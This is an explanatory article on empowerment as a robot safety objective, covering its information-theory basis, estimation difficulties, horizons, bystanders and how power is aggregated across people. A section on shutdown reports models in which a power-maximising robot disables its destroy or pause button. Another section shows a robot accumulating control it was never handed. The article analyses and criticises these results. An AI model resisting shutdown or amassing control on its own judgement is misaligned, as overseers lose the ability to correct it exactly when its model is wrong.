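# Criticisms and limits of Daniel Polani's empowerment as a safety objective

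## What did Salge and Polani propose, and how much did they claim for it?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what it will later perceive. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire in the UK, introduced it in 2005. They wanted a drive general enough for a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a robot, and proposed, roughly, that an agent should keep its options open. In 2017 Polani and his colleague Christoph Salge proposed that a robot act to preserve the empowerment of the people around it. They offered this as a substitute for the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First.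 The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others.

Critics of the proposal doubt that a robot can work out how empowered a person is. They also point out that raising one person's empowerment can lower someone else's, and that people may not want options for their own sake. How much these objections matter depends on what the robot computes and what Salge and Polani said the computation was good for.

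### Actions as signals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, borrowed their mathematics from information theory. A sender puts a signal into a channel, and a receiver gets a possibly garbled signal out. Mutual information is the average number of bits that the received signal carries about the sent one. It depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal, so someone who only ever sends one signal conveys nothing, however good the channel. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the best possible choice of those frequencies. It measures the most that the channel could carry, regardless of how the sender actually uses it.

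To apply this to an agent, treat acting as sending and perceiving as receiving. An agent reads its sensors and picks an action, the action changes the world, and the changed world produces the next sensor reading. This cycle is the perception–action loop. To compute empowerment, one cuts the loop at a single point, by supposing that the agent can pick any sequence of *n* actions regardless of what its sensors show. Empowerment is then the amount of information about that free choice that can turn up in the sensors *n* steps later:

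$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid r)$$

Here *r* is the current state of the world, *Aⁿ* is a sequence of *n* actions starting at time *t*, *S* is the sensor reading at the end, and *p(aⁿ)* is a probability distribution over action sequences. The number *n* is the horizon. The mutual information *I* equals the uncertainty about the final reading minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. An agent therefore scores highly when it can reliably bring about many different readings. The calculation also needs a forward model, an estimate of which readings will follow from which actions.

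Effects that an agent never perceives do not count toward its empowerment. Klyubin and his co-authors give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

### A worked example on a grid

In a world without noise, the formula for empowerment reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor readings the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a survey also titled *Empowerment*. For example, an agent on a square grid might sense only its own location. At each step it can move north, east, south or west, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is.

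| Where the agent stands | Squares reachable in one step | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Long corridor | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Dead end of a long corridor | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | 0 bits |

Because the scale is logarithmic, an option counts for more when the agent has few others. Opening one wall of the sealed cell adds a full bit, while going from the corridor to the open floor adds two squares but only 0.74 bits. Noise also lowers the score. If the open floor were so slippery that every move landed the agent on one of the five squares at random, the agent would still get around, but its empowerment would be zero because its choices would not affect where it ended up.

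A longer horizon brings more of the surroundings into the score. Salge and his co-authors reproduce an early experiment in a ten-by-ten maze, where empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 to 46 reachable squares.

The maximisation in the formula is used to score states, not to choose actions. On open floor, the distribution that achieves the capacity picks each of the five moves equally often, so an agent that acted on it would move at random. An empowerment-driven agent instead works out which states its available actions lead to, scores each state, and takes the action with the highest score, averaging the scores where an action has several possible outcomes. In the dead end, it compares 1 bit for staying with 1.58 bits for stepping out into the corridor, and steps out.

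Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use a cliff to illustrate the difference between having an option and taking it. An agent may score a place at the edge highly because jumping is an extra option there, but it will not jump if its forward model correctly predicts the damage or the long climb back. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that the maximising behaviour is used to score the state and does not model what the human will do. A person's score can therefore include options that the person would never take.

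### Three quantities for three laws

Salge and Polani picked out three channels to measure when a human and a robot share a world. The robot does the choosing in each case, but the channels differ in whose actions and whose sensors go into the formula.

| Quantity | Channel | Law it echoes | Intended effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Human's actions to human's sensors | First | Protects the person and keeps out of the way |
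| Transfer empowerment | Human's actions to robot's sensors | Second | Stays within the person's influence and responds predictably |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors | Third | Avoids damage, breakdown and getting stuck |

If a person is in the grid's corridor and a robot blocks the next square, the person's one-step empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1. If the person is in the dead end and the robot blocks the only exit, it falls to zero. A robot that scores its moves by the person's empowerment will back away in both cases, even without an explicit rule against blocking people.

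In Salge and Polani's main simulation of human empowerment, a person, a robot and a laser beam share a two-dimensional space. The person cannot pass the beam, but the robot can stand in it unharmed and block it, which opens a way through. Salge and Polani mapped the person's empowerment for each position the robot might occupy. Empowerment was highest when the robot was near the right-hand wall, where it blocked the beam, and low when the robot was right beside the person, where it was an obstacle. When the robot was far from the person, its exact position made no difference. The high values near the wall became pronounced only when the person stood close to the beam. A robot that moved to increase the person's empowerment would therefore step into the laser when the person was in a position to cross, and would otherwise have no particular reason to.

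The result is nice but limited. The helpful position follows from a general formula that contains nothing about lasers, but Salge and Polani built the answers to the hard questions into the simulation: which object was the human, what the human could do and what the human could sense. The person's modelled sensors registered only the person's own position, so the calculation treated the beam as a barrier to movement and did not account for pain separately.

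Salge and Polani also wanted transfer empowerment because human empowerment is flat across part of the map, so it gives a robot that has wandered off no signal to come back. In one simulation, the robot shut down whenever the person came within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment was slightly higher in a ring at that distance, because the person's next step could determine whether the robot stopped or kept running. In another, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it had a clear line of sight, and transfer empowerment was high across the area where it could see the person. Any consistent response by the robot can count toward transfer empowerment. Salge and Polani suggest that a person could learn such responses and use them as a kind of gesture language, though they concede that this is far from giving spoken orders.

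Robot empowerment is the original measure put to a new use. A broken robot has no influence on anything it perceives, so its empowerment is zero, and its score falls as it nears breakdown. This was the only part of the proposal that had already been tried to some extent on a physical robot. In 2013, Leu and colleagues built a robot that followed a person while maintaining its own empowerment, which kept it away from walls and out of a narrow passage. The following behavior was hard-coded, and the robot did not calculate the person's empowerment.

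### Why a formula and not a rule

Salge and Polani wanted guidance for robots that would still work in situations no designer had foreseen. The usual safety device, a switch that stops every motor, fails when stopping is dangerous, for instance when someone's life depends on what the robot is doing.

Salge and Polani also saw two problems with rules stated in words. Robots of the time could not connect a word such as "harm" to their own sensor data, yet the Second Law requires a robot to understand any order. Even with better comprehension, the rules would remain ambiguous. Lawyers dispute what counts as harm, and people have argued for decades over the meaning of short amendments to the US constitution. A channel capacity can be defined without such words. It also adapts to the robot's body, because changing the motors or sensors changes the channel while the formula stays the same.

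The argument from comprehension has become less convincing. Heitzig and Potham (2025), who work in the same tradition, assume in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that systems based on language models already understand social norms. The argument from ambiguity holds up better, but it is limited because the formula is exact only once somebody has decided which of a person's actions and perceptions to include. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this choice determines which human capacities the robot will protect.

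### What they claimed, in the paper and in the press

The title of the 2017 paper presents empowerment as a replacement for the Three Laws, but Salge and Polani claim much less in the text. They describe their simulations as proof-of-principle scenarios and their three quantities as heuristics. They expect to reproduce some of the intuitions that make the Laws attractive, but not the behaviour that the Laws prescribe. They deny that the heuristics are a complete and sufficient account of ethical robot behaviour. They think human empowerment is best suited to short encounters with immediate consequences, and they list the forward model, the amount of computation required, the horizon and the weighting of the three quantities as unresolved.

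Salge and Polani also treat safety, compliance and robustness as "secondary to the main robot mission", whereas Asimov's First Law overrides everything else. The robot has a job, and empowerment helps it choose among the ways of doing that job. The paper therefore does not propose human empowerment as the single goal of an autonomous machine.

Public statements that summer went further. The university's press office, in *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017), presented empowerment as a potential replacement for the Laws and mentioned hospital robots and self-driving cars. Polani was more careful in the same release, referring to "possibilities to map such requirements" into formal language. A few weeks later, the journal's publisher quoted him in *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017) as saying that keeping the human safe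 "consists of" the robot acting to increase the human's empowerment. That is close to a definition of safety, and is a stronger claim than any in the paper. In the same release, Salge said only that empowerment might form an important part of robots' ethical behaviour.

In an article for The Conversation, Salge wrote that the principle could underlie "universal guidelines" for keeping humans as safe as possible. He said it would rule out the robot dictatorship of the film *I, Robot*, because confining people lowers their empowerment, but he also wrote that much work remained before the idea would translate into good and safe behaviour in all respects. That November, in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, he said that the method was not yet running on any real robot, because the channel capacity of an agent and a human is hard to compute far ahead in a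 rich environment.

The complaint that empowerment leaves out most of ethics counts against the looser press statements, but Salge and Polani had already conceded the point in print. An example in which a robot harms a person by raising their empowerment over the next few seconds would count against the paper itself.

Other objections concern a later proposal, which Salge and Polani did not make, that human empowerment should be the main objective of advanced AI. Jacob Cannell, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a safe AI simply needs to empower us. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give an AI system one objective, the long-term power of all the humans it affects, and aim to derive obedience and openness to correction from it. They measure that power by the goals people can attain, because they consider channel capacity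 too remote from goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2026) describes a method for tuning language-model assistants to increase their users' empowerment. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the resulting assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. By contrast, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, compare empowerment with two measures that take account of people's goals, and do not claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself.

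## Can a robot measure a person's empowerment well enough to protect it?

A real robot, unlike the one in the laser simulation, would have to work out which object is the person and what that person can do and sense. Salge and Polani concede in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that this is "not a trivial problem". They hope designers could supply a reliable detector of people and a rough model of human movement and perception, and reuse both in many settings.

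### Which abilities the robot counts

Salge and Polani point out that empowerment depends heavily on the choice of sensors. If an agent has only position sensors, its empowerment reflects only mobility, while if it has vision, its empowerment may also reflect which views it can reach. So a robot that models a person as a point on a floor plan could take away their phone without lowering their empowerment score, provided they could still walk to the same places.

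Richer sensors bring a different problem. Cannell notes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a mirror gives an agent much control over what it sees, and that in a text world a command that echoes the agent's words would come close to maximising its score. A robot using this measure could therefore raise people's scores by surrounding them with mirrors. Cannell's remedy is to measure effects on the state of the world instead. But that state includes every speck of dust, so someone still has to decide which differences matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit in a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

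### Ignorance lowers the score as much as noise

Suppose a person can set a switch to one of two positions, and the robot expects the result to come out wrong 10% of the time. A perfect switch would be worth 1 bit. This one is worth

$$C = 1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

A switch that seems unreliable to a robot may be faulty, or it may work and the robot may have a poor model of it. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the two cases are equivalent in terms of empowerment. A robot therefore undervalues whatever it does not understand. If it cannot predict how a wheelchair responds to its user's hands, it will treat the chair as nearly useless and have little reason to keep it within reach. A robot can also overestimate a person's options, for example by counting a jammed fire door as an exit because it wrongly believes the door will open.

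Salge and Polani reply that the robot needs only a local forward model, which predicts the next few sensor readings rather than the whole world. Robots can learn such models while operating, and researchers have used learned models to balance a pendulum and to steer the 2013 person-following robot.

This reply is good for the robot's own empowerment but weaker for a person's. A robot can try out its motors and watch what happens, but it cannot do the same with a person's muscles. The person's empowerment also depends on what would follow from actions the robot may never have seen them take. The reply works best when the person acts through the robot, as with a remote control, because the robot then has the full list of possible commands.

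### What the person knows

It is also unclear whose beliefs belong in the forward model. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, a paper that Polani co-wrote, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the environment's true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. They say the ideal measure would be true empowerment, meaning what the agent can actually do, given its mistaken beliefs and the way its goals narrow its choices. They have no operational definition of it, so they work with the forms they can compute.

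One example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start it has three actions but only 1 bit of empowerment, because left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock and so count as a single option. If it enters an arm, it has to stay there, so its empowerment drops to 0. If it visits the cue first, its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, because it can now predict a different result from each action.

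Reading the cue changes the agent's knowledge but not the maze. This matters for an assistant that knows more than the person it is helping. If the assistant already knows where the cheese is and calculates the person's empowerment from its own knowledge, it gets 1.585 bits before the person has looked at anything, so telling them would not raise their score. To account for the value of telling them, the assistant needs a model of what the person believes. Wilson and colleagues did not face this difficulty because they set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the true probabilities.

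Wilson and colleagues ran into the sensor problem. In a standard software version of the maze, each observation combines a position, a reward and a context, so there are 24 possible observations. Every action leads to a distinct set of observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue. They had to design a smaller maze to show the effect. They suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. That would help, but much of the appeal of human empowerment was that a robot could use it without knowing what people prefer.

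### The cost of an exact answer

Even with a perfect model, calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical. On an open grid, an agent that chooses among five moves at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible action sequences, although it can end up on only 221 squares. If every move works, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of 221, or 7.79 bits. If moves can fail, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It requires the probability of reaching every square under every sequence, about 2.2 billion numbers, and repeatedly adjusts the probability of each sequence until the mutual information stops rising.

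That calculation measures empowerment for only one person in one position. According to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), each state needs a separate optimisation, and each further step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. People have many more than five possible actions, so the number of sequences grows even faster for them.

### What the shortcuts give up

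The simplest shortcut is to try a random sample of sequences and count the different outcomes. Salge and Polani say this works only in discrete, deterministic worlds where the outcomes do not spread out too much. Random sampling also tends to miss options that take sustained effort. Only one of the 9,765,625 sequences leads to the square ten steps due north, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a one in 10,000 chance of including it.

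For continuous movement, researchers often treat the effect of actions as linear and add Gaussian noise. A fast procedure called water-filling can then find the capacity by concentrating the agent's limited effort where it has the most effect. The usual version measures effects around the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing, so it is reliable only for small actions. For example, it can mistake a heavy door for a wall because a light push doesn't move it. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) proposes varying the average action as well, which centres the calculation on something the agent might do, although the calculation is still linear around that point.

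An empowerment score also depends on the assumed noise. In a continuous world without noise, capacity can be infinite, because even the smallest difference in action gives a distinguishable result. *C-STEP* (2026) adds a little noise and shows that its size doesn't affect which states score highest. But it does change the scores, and for a one-dimensional outcome, halving the noise adds one bit to every state's score. A robot can still rank a person's situations, but a score of three bits means little unless the noise level is specified.

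Variational methods train a neural network to predict, from the outcome, which actions led to it. Accurate predictions show that the outcome carries a lot of information about the actions, so the result is a lower bound on empowerment. The method can work without an explicit forward model. However, if the network predicts poorly, the person appears to have little empowerment, and there is no way to tell from the bound how large the error is.

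In *AvE*, another paper Polani co-authored, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) judged the existing methods for continuous worlds too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it. They simulated random actions and used the variance of the end states in place of the capacity. This proxy was good enough to help people land a simulated spacecraft, but it did worse than counting reachable states in a grid test where blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner. When the robot counted reachable states, the person always reached the goal, in 5.24 steps on average. With the variance proxy, the person reached it in 99% of trials and took 8.79 steps on average. Du and colleagues explain that the inaccurate measure occasionally led the robot to block the goal.

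Variance reflects how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. Someone who can reach only two spots, ten metres to the left or ten to the right, has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 100. Someone who can reach all 21 one-metre marks along the same line has 4.39 bits and a variance of about 37. The proxy also assumes that noise is low and equal everywhere. On the slippery floor described earlier, where the agent has no control, the end positions would still vary.

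*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) extends estimation to AI agents that read and write text. Its contrastive method trains a neural network to pick out the text that really came later from texts that came from other runs, once with the agent's action as an input and once without. The estimate is the difference that including the action makes. In a five-by-five grid and a puzzle with 81 positions, where exact values are available, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. When the wording of the grid descriptions varied, the method's typical error was 0.05 bits, against 0.30 for direct counting, which treats each new phrasing as a new state.

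Results on realistic tasks were more mixed. On WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, higher empowerment estimates went with better performance in three of four domains, but there was no relationship in the fourth, shopping. One model did poorly on Reddit tasks but received a high estimate because 40% of its runs strayed onto unrelated outside websites. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models received higher estimates than larger ones because they made up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. An assistant that relied on such scores might conclude that a person was powerful because they kept getting new error messages. Song and colleagues regard scaling to more complex environments as an open challenge, and they measured only language models, not people.

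### How far ahead to look

Even with a faster estimator, somebody would still have to choose the horizon, and the choice can reverse the robot's decision. A person in the middle of a sealed three-by-three room can reach nine squares within three steps, while a person in a long corridor can reach only seven. The two are equal at four steps, and the corridor scores higher from five steps on. A robot with a short horizon would therefore lock someone in the room rather than leave them in the corridor.

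Cannell recounts a similar result from an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues. With a long enough planning horizon, an assistant got out of another agent's way so that the agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, the assistant blocked the path to keep the agent out of a place with few options.

Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation. They write that a robot that maximises human empowerment might stop a bullet or prevent a fall, but would have to look much further ahead to allow for things that are unwelcome now and beneficial later. They compare this with environmental law, which restricts people's freedom in the short term to limit long-term damage. The mathematics allows a long horizon, but each added step requires more computation, and a forward model that predicts the next few seconds adequately may be useless over several years.

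### Plans that cannot change midway

The original formula also fixes the whole action sequence in advance. In the T-maze with a two-step horizon, a fixed plan such as "visit the cue, then go left" leads to cheese only half the time, because the agent cannot act on what the cue reveals. It can reliably control only whether it ends up in an arm or at the cue, which is worth 1 bit. If it can react to the cue, it can choose to end up with the cheese, with the shock or at the cue, which is worth 1.585 bits. Salge and Polani give this limitation as their reason for not attempting true multi-agent empowerment, in which a person and a robot respond to each other as they go.

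*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes how Capdepuy, in 2011, allowed the agent to react and replaced mutual information with directed information, which links each outcome only to the actions that came before it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply a version of this to the whole path and note that it never gives a lower score than fixed action sequences do. This makes the calculation harder, because the maximisation now covers every possible rule for responding to what has happened so far.

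### Equal scores, unequal control

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) object that the horizon is arbitrary. They also note that two states can have the same empowerment at every horizon even though one gives more control over the path.

Empowerment considers only where a person can end up, so it can miss differences in the routes open to them. In each of two imaginary towns, a person spends the afternoon at the library or the pool and the evening at the cinema or the theatre. In the first town, the only bus from the library goes to the cinema, and the only bus from the pool goes to the theatre. In the second, buses run from both the library and the pool to both the cinema and the theatre. A person in either town has two options, or 1 bit of empowerment, whether it is measured one step ahead or two. But only in the second town can they go to the library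 and then the theatre.

Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity from actions to whole paths instead. The first town then scores 1 bit for its two paths, and the second scores 2 bits for its four. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure with this property. So the counterexample refutes the 2005 formula, but not the general idea of using channel capacity. However, counting paths also raises the score when there are more ways to walk to the same places. On the open grid, 9,765,625 paths lead to the 221 squares, so the ten-step score rises from 7.79 to 23.2 bits even though no more squares can be reached.

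### Options that exist only on paper

All these versions of capacity include actions that a person could physically perform but would never find. Cannell's example is a reasonably short sequence of keystrokes that would give whoever typed it control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Anyone with a keyboard could type it, so a naive calculation counts the money as already under their control. Cannell hopes that practical approximations will reduce the problem, and argues that any powerful AI will have to solve it anyway to plan its own actions. Even if so, an assistant needs to know what a particular person can work out, which may be very different from what the assistant can work out.

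One alternative is effective empowerment, which Song and colleagues estimate. It is the information that an agent's actions carry about the future under the behaviour the agent actually follows, with no maximisation. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, it can never exceed the capacity. This measure leaves out the cryptocurrency, but it can also leave out too much. Wilson and colleagues observe that an agent that loves cheese will always visit the cue and then take the cheese, so a measure restricted to what the agent will actually do gives it zero. The same measure would make a person with settled habits look just as powerless.

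Heitzig and Potham, in their 2025 paper, count the goals that a person with limited knowledge and imperfect judgement could reach. Their metric for a person *h* in state *s* is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Here *V* is the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if they pursued it, according to the robot's model of their beliefs, habits and mistakes. The robot does not need to know which goal the person has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can attain for certain are together worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are together worth 0 bits.

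The metric gives a definite answer to the question of how many options a robot should offer. Suppose that each of *k* options fulfils a different goal, and that the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1), where a higher β means better judgement. Setting the derivative of *W* to zero gives the best menu size:

$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is 6.4, or about six options.

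| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig–Potham power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | 6.64 | −1.05 |

A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options for ever. The Heitzig–Potham metric avoids this but requires the robot to know more about the person. Heitzig and Potham warn of the risk of "wishful thinking" about parameters such as β. The best menu has 19 options at β = 3, six at β = 2 and two at β = 1, so small errors matter. A robot that took someone's β to be 1 when it was 2 would cut their menu from six options to two and calculate that their power had increased.

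## Whose empowerment wins when robot, user and bystanders compete?

Even a robot that could measure everyone's empowerment exactly would have to decide whose to protect. Salge and Polani point out in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that control over a shared variable is a limited resource, so if one agent has full control, the other has none.

In the simulation where the robot shuts down near people, robot empowerment begins to drop in exactly the ring where transfer empowerment is higher. The person and the robot are competing over the robot's position, so the robot loses any control over it that the person gains. Salge and Polani therefore prefer to measure transfer empowerment from human to robot. A robot that maximised it in the other direction, from its own actions to the person's sensors, would have an incentive to take control away from the person.

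How much control an agent loses to another depends on how well it can predict the other's actions. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one changes the light. If the robot leaves its switch alone, the person has 1 bit of empowerment over the light. If the robot flips its switch at random 10% of the time, the person has 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, the person has none. The robot's empowerment falls by the same amounts when the person flips at random.

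### Why a self-protecting robot avoids people

A robot that tries to preserve its own empowerment has a reason to keep away from people it cannot predict. Salge and Polani ran the shutdown simulation with two models of how the person would move over the next three steps, changing nothing else. Under the more accurate model, which predicted that the person would head for the upper left, the zone of low robot empowerment shifted and its edges became sharper. A robot with a good model of the person can stand closer without losing control, as long as it stays out of the person's path.

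In 2016, Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton used empowerment to control a companion character in a dungeon game. The player could kill the companion with an arrow. The companion's forward model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, so every position in the line of fire carried a chance of death, and the companion kept away from the player it was supposed to accompany. They reduced the problem by adding a "trust" assumption that the player would never do anything that cut the companion's empowerment to zero.

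The fix works in the game because the designers knew the player was friendly. A robot in a public place would have to work out whom to trust. If it trusted everybody, it would not step back from a person who really was about to hit it.

### How to weigh the three quantities

One could rank human, transfer and robot empowerment as Asimov ranked his laws, consulting the lower ones only to break ties. Salge and Polani reject this because ties would almost never occur. Some action nearly always raises human empowerment slightly, and the robot would take it regardless of the other two quantities, even accepting its own destruction to gain the person a thousandth of a bit.

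A weighted sum avoids this, and the game companion used one. In one scene, enemies threatened both the companion and the player. The companion saved itself first, while the player took minor damage, and then killed the enemies. This breaks Asimov's ranking, but a player might sensibly give up a life point to keep a companion. Salge and Polani also imagine a robot that can save every robot on Earth by giving one person a scratch. A strict reading of the Laws forbids the scratch, although most people would probably allow it. A weighted sum can allow it too, but somebody has to choose the weights. Salge and Polani expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment, but do not say how much more.

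Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot that looked far enough ahead might need to consider only human empowerment, because people build robots to extend their own options. It would keep itself in working order because a broken robot cannot help anyone later, and it would respond reliably to people because that lets them do more. Losing every robot would greatly reduce human empowerment, so it would outweigh a scratch to a person. Self-preservation and responsiveness would then be short-term proxies for long-term human empowerment, which would also determine how much weight each one gets. Salge and Polani did not simulate this.

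### Would the robot let people switch it off?

Shutdown is a hard test for the conjecture because a robot that protects itself and responds to people has reasons both to resist and to comply. Heitzig and Potham have analysed shutdown, but with their own metric, which counts attainable goals. Their results show what can happen when a robot maximises people's long-term power by that metric, but do not establish what would happen if it used channel capacity instead.

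In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot can enable or disable two buttons. One pauses the robot until the person presses it again, and the other destroys the robot. They find that, for most settings, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button enabled. In one example, the person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, where power is roughly the number of goals the person can attain. Enabling the pause button adds 1, since the person might want to pause the robot. The robot weighs this gain against the chance of a press multiplied by the 10 units of power the person loses during a pause. It leaves the button enabled if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

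A more helpful robot is harder to stop. If its help raised the person's power from 50 to 100, the same formula would have it disable the pause button once it expected the person to press it more than about 1% of the time. The condition for the destroy button is stricter because the loss is permanent. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if there is a 0.1% chance that the person presses it at each step, the robot leaves it on only if the person would keep at least about 92 of the 100 units of power without the robot.

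This supports half of the conjecture. Self-preservation follows from concern for people's long-term power, but it can override an order to stop, which puts Asimov's Third Law above his Second. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power by its own metric, so it is not clear that the refusal is undesirable. This defence assumes that the robot's model is right. But people need an off switch most when the model is wrong, and the robot would use that same model to decide whether to leave the switch enabled. The person in the example also presses the buttons at a fixed rate, so the robot cannot learn from a press that something has gone wrong.

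Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start to minimise human power. That should make the destroy button more valuable, although they do not rework the example to check. The trust assumption from the dungeon game would also help, though in an odd way, because the robot in their model leaves both buttons on when it is nearly certain nobody will press either. A third option is to keep transfer empowerment as a separate quantity, since it was higher where the person could stop the robot, but that would bring back the problem of choosing weights.

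A robot may also gain power inadvertently. Heitzig and Potham imagine one that opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control part of the world. In every box, a person can read the labels on fewer than half the switches. The robot hands over the readable switches because that raises the person's power. It keeps the rest because handing over switches the person cannot use would only delay the next box. If each box holds ten switches and four are readable, after 100 boxes the person has 400 switches and the robot has 600. If the next box opens only after somebody has flipped the leftover switches, the robot will flip them.

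Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether a robot gaining extra control is a problem while the person's power is also growing, but their objective does not limit the robot's share of power. In Salge and Polani's three-part version, the extra control could even count in the robot's favour, as robot empowerment.

### What happens to bystanders

The discussion so far has involved only one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025, since revised) adds a bystander whom the assistant does not serve. The paper defines an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's empowerment, summed over an episode, is lower than it would be with a randomly acting reference assistant in the same place.

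The study uses effective empowerment, not channel capacity. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues try each possible first move equally often, then let everyone move at random until three steps have passed. The score is how much information the first move carries about where the agent ends up.

The experiments use 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes, where the user and the bystander each walk to a goal that reappears elsewhere once they reach it. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

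| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowerment's range is 27% to 56%. The 96% in the abstract's range of 27–96% comes from goal inference, the rival objective, though the abstract could leave the impression that empowerment is to blame. The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where empowerment does better. The study therefore gives good reason not to serve one user and ignore everyone else, but little reason to replace empowerment with goal inference.

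Freezing holds the bystander still for three steps. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. They suggest that the empowerment assistant has less reason to intervene because the user's empowerment score already assumes a bystander who moves at random. This second explanation fits poorly with Salge and Polani's point that unpredictable neighbours lower an agent's empowerment, which should give the assistant a reason to freeze them. The low figure of 27% may therefore depend on how the study estimates empowerment.

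Assistants that maximised empowerment also caused harm directly. In one layout, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The goal-inferring assistant did not do this.

The percentages also depend on the random baseline. In another layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the assistant never moves the box that blocks the way. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box, but it would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. The program that generates the layouts also traps the user at the start and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path, so the bystander often has more to lose. The results show that an assistant can easily disempower a bystander without being instructed to, but they are weak evidence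 of how often this would happen in a home or an office.

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which an agent had to pick up a key before its goal counted. Maximising only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than in the main experiment. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

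### Adding up many people's power

A plain sum of bits allows a large gain for one person to pay for another's total loss. Heitzig and Potham designed their total to prevent this. If $I_h$ is the power of person *h* in bits, the total is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

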